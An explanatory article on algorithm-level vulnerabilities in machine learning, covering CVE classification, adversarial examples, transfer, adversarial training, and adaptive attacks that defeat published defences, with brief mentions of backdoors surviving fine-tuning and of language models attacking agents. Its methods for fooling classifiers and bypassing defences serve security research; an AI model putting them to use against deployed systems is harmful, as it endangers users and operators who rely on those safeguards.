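# Algorithm-Level Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning: How They Are Found, Spread, Reported and Fixed

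## What an algorithm-level vulnerability is

Machine learning is a way of making software from data. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers give it many labelled pictures and run a numerical procedure that finds settings which separate the two, rather than writing out the rules themselves. An algorithm-level vulnerability is a security flaw in the procedure itself, not in one program's code for carrying it out. Every library, protocol and product that uses the procedure has the flaw, and careful programming does not remove it. In one well-known case, a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier give a photograph the wrong label. In another, an attacker hides text in a web page to take over a chatbot that was only supposed to summarise the page.

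In software security, "vulnerability" covers more than bugs. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that relays flaw reports between finders and vendors, uses the term for any "set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy. The policy may be explicit, such as a rule that only payroll staff may open salary files, or implicit, such as the expectation that strangers cannot read one's email. Causes include defects in code, design decisions, settings, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the surroundings. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known vulnerability in a product an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) use CERT/CC's wording but also require a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

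For a machine-learning product, the policy is often hard to write down because nobody promises that a classifier will always be right. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, suggest that an acceptable error rate might serve as the policy. Suppose a face-recognition gate is allowed to admit one stranger in ten thousand. An attacker who can produce that rare mistake at will has broken the policy, even if the gate's error rate on ordinary visitors has not changed. A system's vulnerabilities also depend on its surroundings. Stickers on stop signs did not make image classifiers vulnerable until the classifiers were put in cars, just as buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes.

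### The four levels

Spring and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, sort vulnerabilities by how abstract the flawed thing is. The most specific level is configuration, where the software is sound but someone has set it up badly. Their example is a Linux computer on which an administrator has left the directory of basic system commands writable by any user. The flaw affects only that machine, and correcting one permission fixes it.

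The level above configuration is implementation, the source code or finished program that a vendor distributes. For example, version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server contained the flaw CVE-2017-9788, so every installation of that version had the flaw until its owner installed a newer one.

A protocol is an agreed way for devices to exchange information, and each manufacturer writes its own code to implement it. If the protocol itself is flawed, as with a Bluetooth flaw catalogued in 2019 (CVE-2019-9506), two manufacturers that share no code will both ship the flaw by following the specification correctly.

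A weakness in an algorithm can affect everything that depends on it. In the early 1990s cryptanalysts found weaknesses in DES, a standard method of encryption. Protocols that relied on DES inherited the weaknesses, as did the programs that implemented those protocols and the computers that ran the programs. Such discoveries later became rare. Spring and colleagues date the last one in ordinary computing to about 2008, when practical attacks on the MD5 hash function appeared.

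A product can inherit a flaw without being open to attack. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, because a particular installation may lack the setting an attack needs. A product can also use a weak algorithm where no attacker ever supplies the input.

Under the CVE Program's rules, whether a flaw belongs to a method or to the programs that use it badly depends on whether the method can be used securely. If it can, each program that fails to do so has its own vulnerability; if it can't, all the programs that use it share a single vulnerability. For example, floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to handle fractions, produces errors that have led to security holes. Spring and colleagues attribute these holes to the individual programs because programmers know how to guard against the errors.

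### Models, weights and training

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, the function is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, so the same code gives different outputs with different weights. A CERT/CC note of March 2020 uses the notation f(θ, x) for this function, where x is the input and θ is the full set of weights.

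Training is the search for good weights. It needs a loss function L, a formula that gives a large number when the model's output is far from the correct answer y and a small number when it is close. The aim is to

choose θ to minimise E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ],

where E means the average over the data. For a large network nobody can compute the exact minimum in practice, so engineers settle for a good approximation, which they usually find by gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Every step of the procedure moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction:

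new θ = old θ − η × ∇L,

where η is the step size. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x, and one training example with input 2 and correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient at that point is −16, so a step of size 0.05 raises w to 1.8, which lifts the prediction to 3.6 and cuts the error to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3. Large systems do the same with billions of weights, estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

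Nobody writes a trained model's behaviour by hand, which matters for security. A programmer can read the training code line by line and find it correct, even though the resulting weights give absurd answers to some inputs.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed and the system applies them to new inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore distinguishes between a training stage and a deployment stage. An attacker with access to the training data can influence the weights, while one who attacks after deployment usually has to work with the system's inputs and outputs.

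Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most take a model that another organisation has trained on a huge, general dataset and train it further on a smaller dataset suited to their purpose, which is called fine-tuning. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In their initial, general training, they learn to predict the next token in text gathered largely from the internet. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

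### One product, from method to service

Faster R-CNN is a method for finding and labelling objects in pictures. Its inventors published it in 2015 with MATLAB code and later released a Python version. Other programmers wrote their own versions for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, three common toolkits. The torchvision library offers one of these versions with weights trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. A company that wants to sell intruder-detecting cameras could download the library and the weights and connect them to a camera without training anything.

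A factory password left unchanged on the camera would be a configuration flaw. A mistake in the code that opens image files would be an implementation vulnerability, and a patch would fix it. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) found three such bugs in OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library. One made OpenCV draw certain image files incorrectly, so its face detector missed a face that any person could see. The fault was in the drawing code, although it looked like a weakness of face detection, and a correct program for the same method would not have it.

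A printed T-shirt is a harder problem for the camera company. Xu and other researchers designed a pattern that hid its wearer from a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO and from YOLOv2, which has a different design. They did not specify which copies of the weights they had attacked, but Spring and colleagues judged the description detailed enough to conclude that the torchvision version was also vulnerable. There is no bug to patch, and an intruder wearing the shirt would still go undetected if the library were rewritten in another language.

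Locating the flaw is harder here than it was with DES. The pattern might succeed because of how the networks learn, the photographs in COCO, or how each detector is built. Spring and colleagues leave open whether it would be better to assign the flaw to the training data or the software framework. The argument for blaming the training method is that the weakness appears in many kinds of system. CERT/CC's note, which classes the weakness as one in the algorithm, gives examples from speech recognition, face recognition and Tesla's driver-assistance system, which have little in common apart from neural networks trained by gradient descent. The chain from Faster R-CNN to the camera also includes no real protocol, and Spring and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering of protocol and algorithm reflects the history of network security.

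### Where trained models fit badly

The file of weights fits the four levels worst. It is not code in the usual sense, because it contains no instruction that a programmer could find and correct. It is also not an algorithm, only the result of running one algorithm on one set of data. Yet people treat it as a product. It has a version, people who did not train it download it, and it may stay in use for years. At least one flaw of this kind has been catalogued. CVE-2019-8760 identifies a weakness in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

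NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the opposite view. It argues that a model fooled by an attacker is still computing what its weights prescribe, so the fault lies with the application that let the attacker reach it, just as a database is not to blame when a website passes on a malicious query. NVIDIA allows a partial exception for weights that someone deliberately corrupted during training. The database comparison seems too favourable to the model, because web developers have dependable ways to keep malicious queries out, whereas CERT/CC's note warns that defences based on pre-processing the data fail once the attacker knows about them. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds the practical difficulty that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Unlike a server, which an intruder has either entered or not, a classifier makes some mistakes even when nobody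 is attacking it.

Flaws can also spread from one product to another through weights. A fine-tuned copy of a *Faster R-CNN* model inherits the original's weights as well as its method, while a version written afresh and trained on new data inherits only the method. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction, counting a model as derived from another if it reuses the other's weights, but not if it merely uses the same architecture or code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced 146 descendants of a single IBM language model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. Many were fine-tuned versions or compressed copies.

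Their study compared the models' published descriptions rather than their behaviour, so it shows where a flaw in the weights could spread but not whether it does. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may weaken the flaw, but not reliably. NIST cites research in which a hidden backdoor, planted in a model before release, survived later fine-tuning by its users.

### Attacks, errors and repairs

Adversarial weaknesses, such as the T-shirt, are flaws that do harm only when someone exploits them on purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and classifies seven of them as breaking no access rule in the traditional technical sense. In those seven, the attacker submits a picture or a question as any customer would, without a stolen password. A definition of a vulnerability that required unauthorized access would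 exclude them, so the definition has to rely on implicit policy.

The same paper distinguishes these attacks from unintentional failures, in which a system does something unsafe with no attacker present, such as when a camera image is tilted or noisy. A structural weakness is narrower. It is a flaw built into a method that makes it give wrong results or leak information even when nobody attacks. One example is an image-shrinking routine that skips most of the pixels, which distorts ordinary images. Attackers can also exploit structural weaknesses, in this case by hiding one image inside another.

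Under the CVE Program's rules, a structural weakness with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Security impacts include giving an attacker more access, reducing availability, or breaching security policy in some other way. For example, a mistake in a training algorithm's formula could make models slightly less accurate. This is only an error in a program that recommends films, but if it lets an attacker get a file past a malware filter, it is a vulnerability, even if no one has tried. The classification is clearer for privacy methods, because a promise to hide individual records is itself a security policy, and a method that leaks the records breaches it.

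An error can also become a vulnerability later, even if the method doesn't change. The rules allow for this and include the example of encryption that became insecure as computers grew faster.

A fix removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place and makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Spring and colleagues give the example of SMB, a file-sharing protocol that administrators protect by exposing it only to a trusted local network. For the detector that overlooks the T-shirt, they suggest infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated pictures to the training data, is also a mitigation. According to CERT/CC's note, it makes attacks much harder but guarantees nothing. Fixing an algorithm-level vulnerability means changing the method. If the flaw is in training, the models usually have to be retrained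 too, because updating the library doesn't change existing weights.

Such a flaw goes through several stages, not always in the same order. Someone describes it, usually in a research paper. Researchers work out why it happens, which may take years. Someone shows that it can be exploited in a deployed system and not only in a laboratory. Someone reports it to the people who could fix it. In software security the report usually comes before publication, a practice called coordinated disclosure, but Spring and colleagues observe that researchers who attack machine learning tend to publish without warning anyone. Maintainers then fix the libraries, if they know how. Finally, vendors build the fix into their products and customers install it, which CERT/CC treats as a separate job from fixing the product itself. A vendor that copied the old code years earlier, or still uses weights trained with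 it, may never receive the fix.

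## Adversarial examples: small changes that fool trained classifiers

The T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Most research on such inputs uses digital pictures, where the size of a change is easy to measure. Let f be a trained classifier and x a picture that it labels correctly. An adversarial example is a second picture x′ such that

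f(x′) ≠ f(x), while the distance between x and x′ is at most e.

The limit e has to be small enough that a person would still give both pictures the same label. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single number in the picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Software usually rescales them from 0–255 to 0–1, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each number by up to eight steps on the original scale.

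An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the flaw, because it measures how often the classifier is right on typical pictures. An attacker instead searches slight variations of one picture for the one the classifier handles worst. A classifier can score 94% on the test and still have an adversarial example close to nearly every test picture.

### How small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero:

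score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Every input then contributes e times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and e = 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96, and each input contributes only about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half of them lower the score. If every weight has size 0.01, the standard deviation of the random shift is e × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The deliberate change shifts the score about 55 times as much, and the gap widens with the number of inputs. This is why a classifier can correctly label images from a noisy camera but still fail when an attacker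 alters the picture no more than the noise does.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

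A neural network has no single list of weights to consult, but the gradient can take its place. Training holds the picture fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors, the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + e × sign( ∇ₓL( f(θ, x), y ) ),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the numbers in the picture instead of the weights, and "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. With e = 0.25, the attack made a neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. By October 2016 programmers could call the attack as a ready-made function, which the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents.

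The gradient at the original picture becomes a poorer guide as the picture changes, so the repeated attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the picture outside the limit e, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and others with extending the one-step method in this way in 2016, and with aiming it at a chosen wrong label. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran a hundred-step attack on a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. At e = 8/255, the attack reduced the network's accuracy from 94.1% to 0.7%.

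### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were exploiting the weakness before researchers had a theory of it. Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail and adds up the scores. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers soon learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Each innocent word lowers the total a little, much as each pixel does in the linear case. Dalvi and his colleagues modeled the contest as a game in which every alteration carries a penalty for the spammer. They worked out which set of alterations would get a message through with the lowest total penalty, and designed a filter that anticipated it.

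Their spammer knew every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the filter first. Attacks were also difficult in practice. At a 2004 conference, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the email filter POPFile. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical, as he later summarized in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

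These results left open whether more complicated classifiers had the same weakness, and for some years many researchers expected that they would not. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, gives an example from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version of the detector. They supposed that the nonlinear transformation hid from the attacker which features mattered. But their attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that the nonlinear version could resist an attack built for it.

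Biggio, Corona and others, including Šrndić and Laskov, built such an attack the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). It used the repeated gradient method on detectors that count keywords in a PDF file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. Linear detectors almost always failed after five to ten additions. Nonlinear support vector machines, which separate classes with a curved boundary, took somewhat more additions to fool. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but had neither the trained classifier nor its training files. The attacker then trained a substitute on 100 other files, labelled by the real detector.

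Neural networks, however, seemed much harder to evade. In large regions their scores barely changed from one file to the next, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each file towards known harmless ones, the attack made progress again. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) later produced the same stalling in support vector machines by changing one setting, with no loss of accuracy. They presented this as a defence against gradient attacks, but it seems fragile, since an adversarial example may lie nearby even where there is no gradient to follow, and the same paper describes an attack that works better on problems with several classes.

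Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to overturn their earlier conclusion. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) lists Šrndić's work among the first to show that deployed PDF malware detectors were vulnerable.

Deep networks for image recognition came into the story by another route. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what such networks had learned. For a given picture x they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give a chosen label l:

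minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in the permitted range.

According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected to see substantial changes to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average alteration was only about 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two steps of brightness out of 255. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

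This finding ruled out old-fashioned classifiers and hand-picked features, such as word counts, as the sole cause of the weakness. To explain it, Szegedy and his co-authors guessed that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near every picture, just as there is a fraction near every number.

### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and his co-authors thought near-linear behavior could explain adversarial examples without such pockets. Designers build neural networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Small changes should therefore add up in a network much as they do in a linear classifier. The success of the one-step attack supports this view, since the attack relies on a linear approximation. So does the fact that a classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the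 altered digits.

The literal version of this explanation has not held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and traced the straight line from a picture to its adversarial counterpart. If the explanation were right, both ends would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. An older result also counts against the explanation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the one-step attack causes errors on about 63–69% of pictures for every e from 2 to 32 brightness steps. In a linear classifier, a change sixteen times as large would shift the score sixteen times as far, and the error rate would presumably climb much more. A weaker claim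 survives, that over short distances the gradient is a good enough guide for many small contributions to add up.

Linearity also says little about why a network should give weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function φ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

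E[ y × φ(x) ] > 0,

meaning that on average it points to the correct class. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y × φ(x + δ) ] > 0.

Some features pass only the first test. A faint texture that tends to accompany cats might be one. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor ears over the texture, and an attacker can change the classifier's label by altering the texture.

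To test this, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to any person. They gave each CIFAR-10 picture a new label chosen at random, then made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network also gave it that label. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might now be labelled a ship. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently matched the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still reached 43.7%. The adversarial changes must have contained something that also helps to classify normal pictures.

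It is hard to see how random blind spots could produce that result, but the result does not apply to every adversarial example. Ilyas and his co-authors acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing. Crawford and colleagues repeated his construction, and networks trained on the resulting pictures scored 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly what guessing would give. After small random rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts, 85.7% of these examples returned to their correct label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and her co-authors call them adversarial bugs and link them to places where the loss changes sharply over a short distance.

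Researchers also disagree about what counts as a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. By contrast, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed from many networks for the same picture cancels much of the noise and can leave shapes that people recognise, such as a frog. Some of the patterns may therefore be more recognisable to people than they appear in any single attack.

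A third kind of explanation relies on geometry rather than on what the network has learned. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small set of errors can be close to almost every point. Suppose that pictures were random points with 3,072 independent coordinates, each following a standard bell curve, and that a classifier made mistakes on 1% of them. A typical point would lie about 55 units from the centre, and at least half of all points would lie within 2.33 units of a mistake, however the mistakes were arranged. A random step of that length would seldom reach a mistake, but an attacker who knew the right direction could reach one from any of those points.

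Real photographs are not spread out like this, and Ilyas and his co-authors object that geometric theories often fail to match what happens in practice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) brings the theory closer to real designs by studying the type of network long standard in image recognition, but training could still find one of the exceptions to a theorem about most networks. Dimension cannot be the whole cause, because two networks with the same inputs can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled, as the results of adversarial training below show.

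The three accounts are compatible. Geometry makes nearby errors likely, near-linear behaviour makes them quick to find, and fragile features determine which changes fool the classifier. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that near-linearity also explains why the same change can fool networks that share no weights, while Ilyas and his co-authors attribute this to fragile features that all the networks have learned.

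### How the flaw spreads without shared code

Transfer is the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. To test it, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks separately on each, so that networks from different halves shared neither weights nor training pictures. Adversarial examples made for a network from one half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design from the other half, modestly above the 2.4% caused by random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. The enlarged changes caused a 98% error rate in a network that had a different design but was trained on the same half as the original network.

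Crawford and her co-authors studied the role of size more closely. They attacked one ResNet-50 and checked the results against four others, trained on the same pictures by the same procedure but from different random starting weights. They scored each attack from 0, if it left the four networks' combined prediction unchanged, to about 1, if it changed the prediction as much as swapping in an ordinary picture of the other class would. At e = 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, so they exploited quirks of a single network. At 8/255, only 0.2% scored that low, and the attacks mostly disturbed patterns that all five networks had learned. This fits the jump that Szegedy and his co-authors saw, although identical designs and training data make transfer easier here than it would be between two companies' products.

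The features account predicts this, and Ilyas and his co-authors found further support for it. They used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabelled pictures, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes patterns that transfer across pictures as well as networks. Each pattern causes errors when added to most natural images.

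Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore weak protection. An attacker can train a substitute, as in the PDF experiment, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real product.

Inheritance is more direct, because the models share weights. In the simplest case, a product keeps a borrowed network g unchanged and adds its own small classifier h, so it computes h(g(x)) for an input x. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a detergent bottle until g gives nearly the same output as for a cup. h will then handle the bottle as it would a cup. If g is public, the attacker can do most of this work without seeing h.

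Biggio and Roli describe an experiment of this type on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network turned each camera image into a list of features, and a separate classifier used these to recognise 28 kinds of object, including cups and detergents. The experimenters tried three classifiers on top of the same network: a linear one, a nonlinear one, and one that rejected any input whose features were unlike those of its training examples. All three became less accurate as the permitted change to the image grew. The rejection rule helped only against small changes. With larger ones, the features of an altered object became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like an object of that class. Biggio and Roli trace the problem to the underlying network, which would stay the same if only the classifier were replaced.

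Szegedy and his co-authors had seen the same effect in 2013. They added a car detector to a network of about a billion weights that others had trained on roughly ten million YouTube images, and small changes to the input images made the detector miss cars. In both cases the borrowed weights stayed frozen, which makes a model most likely to inherit the vulnerability. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so an attack designed on the public original may become less effective. The fine-tuned model would still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it, because fine-tuning is the same kind of training.

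### Adversarial training and its costs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over δ of L( f(θ, x + δ), y ) ], where no element of δ exceeds e.

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand the attack. Old attacks lose their effect as the weights change, so the procedure must generate new ones throughout training. For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer, the shift of e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) derived above, and the procedure amounts to training with every score moved that far in the wrong direction. For a neural network, nobody can compute the exact maximum in practice, so engineers approximate it with a gradient attack,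 which is one reason the result carries no guarantee.

Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training in 2013, but their method of finding adversarial examples was too slow for wide use. The one-step attack made adversarial training practical a year later. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut a digit classifier's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size was almost useless, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants, as expected given that random changes tend to cancel out. Adversarial training also made the classifier slightly better at reading unaltered digits, so robustness did not seem to reduce ordinary accuracy.

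On harder pictures it does not. These are the accuracies that Crawford and her co-authors measured for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using a hundred-step attack:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | e = 3/255 | e = 8/255 | e = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the error rate on unaltered pictures, from 5.9% to 12.2%, but the network then withstood most attacks at 8/255. The 61.6% figure probably overstates the network's robustness, because each attack aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. ResNet-50 is also a mid-sized network, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't show the best the method can achieve.

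Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because adversarial training discourages the network from using fragile features, some of which help to classify normal pictures. Measurements by Crawford and her co-authors agree with this. In the ordinary network, an average change of 0.013 per pixel was enough to disturb the features that separately trained copies relied on. In the adversarially trained network, it took 0.051, about four times as much.

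If the inner attack takes ten steps, each weight update needs ten extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the attack. A one-step attack only doubles the computation, but it trains the network against a weaker attack.

The protection also weakens outside the limits chosen in training, as the last column of the table shows. A network trained on small changes to every pixel has not been trained on large changes to a few pixels, such as those a printed T-shirt makes. Even so, adversarial training has held up better than the many defences that failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

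### Four dates

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First described | 2004 for spam filters, by Dalvi and colleagues and others; December 2013 for deep networks, by Szegedy and colleagues |
| First shown on a deployed system | By August 2004, when spammers were already fooling filters in daily use. For neural networks in cars, CERT/CC records a demonstration in March 2019 in which stickers on a closed road course made a Tesla change lanes |
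| First fix or mitigation shipped | No fix. Spam filters had countermeasures by August 2004, which spammers then worked around. For neural networks, researchers published adversarial training in December 2013 and a practical version in December 2014 |
| Status in late 2026 | Unfixed. In results from January 2026, an ordinary network kept 0.7% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one 61.6% |

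## Testing defences and searching for flaws automatically

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many such defences failed because their inventors had tested them only against fixed and fairly weak attacks.

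A little notation shows why such a test misleads. The true accuracy of a defended classifier f under attack is

R = the share of pictures x for which f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ.

Nobody can try every change. A test attack finds one change δₐ for each picture, and the tester measures

Rₐ = the share of pictures for which f(x + δₐ) = y.

A picture that withstands every change also withstands the one the attack found, so Rₐ can be higher than R but never lower. Suppose an attack fails on 600 of 1,000 pictures and the defence's inventors report 60% accuracy. A better search might succeed on 590 of those 600, which would put the true figure at 1% or less, and the first test would not reveal this. A defender has to rule out every possible attack, because a single one that works is enough to refute the defence.

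### The steps of an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In this literature, the attacker is usually a researcher checking a published result, who begins by stating what the attack may do. In a white-box test, the attacker has the network's design, its weights and the defence's code. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If a defence uses random numbers, the attacker may know how it draws them but not which ones will come up. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) kept their changes to inputs within the limits set by each defence's inventors, because larger changes would not have tested the inventors' results.

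The attacker then looks for the step on which the defence depends. One detector from 2019 adds random noise to a picture and compares the classifier's logits before and after. The logits barely change for an ordinary picture but change a lot for a typical adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this difference resulted from how the standard attacks work. Some stop at the smallest change that fools the classifier, which leaves the picture so close to the boundary between two labels that noise pushes it back across. Others continue until the classifier is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both effects by searching for changes that gave a picture the same logits as an ordinary picture of another class, and the detection rate fell from the published 71.4% to 17%. When they also accounted for the noise during the search, the rate fell to zero.

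Often the defence works by blocking the search for adversarial examples, and the attacker has to replace the part that blocks it. Suppose a defence cleans each picture with a function g before classifying it, so that the system computes f(g(x)), and suppose g rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth. By the chain rule,

slope of f(g(x)) = slope of f at g(x) × slope of g at x.

Rounding turns a smooth ramp into a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, so the second factor, the slope of g, is zero, and so is the gradient that the attack needs. But the staircase still climbs at the same overall rate as the ramp, because g(x) is always close to x. The attacker therefore runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, then uses 1 in place of the slope of g when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Athalye and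 colleagues found that the attack was much less effective, or failed, when they also replaced g in the forward calculation.

If a defence randomly resizes or shifts each picture, the gradient from a single random draw may point the wrong way, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws. Other defences clean the picture through a long loop of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, so that the gradient no longer has to be calculated through the loop.

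Finally, the attacker checks that success rises with effort. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search has stalled:

- a one-step attack does better than a repeated one
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses
- a larger permitted change does not raise the success rate
- unlimited changes do not bring accuracy down to zero.

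These signs can reveal a bad test, but their absence doesn't prove that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat passing the checklist as proof of soundness, although some defences hide their gradients without showing the usual signs.

Language models, too, can seem almost immune to attack if a tester stops after one attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used language models to attack agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as handling documents. The attacking model saw how the agent had responded to earlier attempts, but the agent had no memory of them. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests when only the first attempt counted, and in 7.9–16.8% when the attacker had fifteen attempts.

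### Three rounds of broken defences

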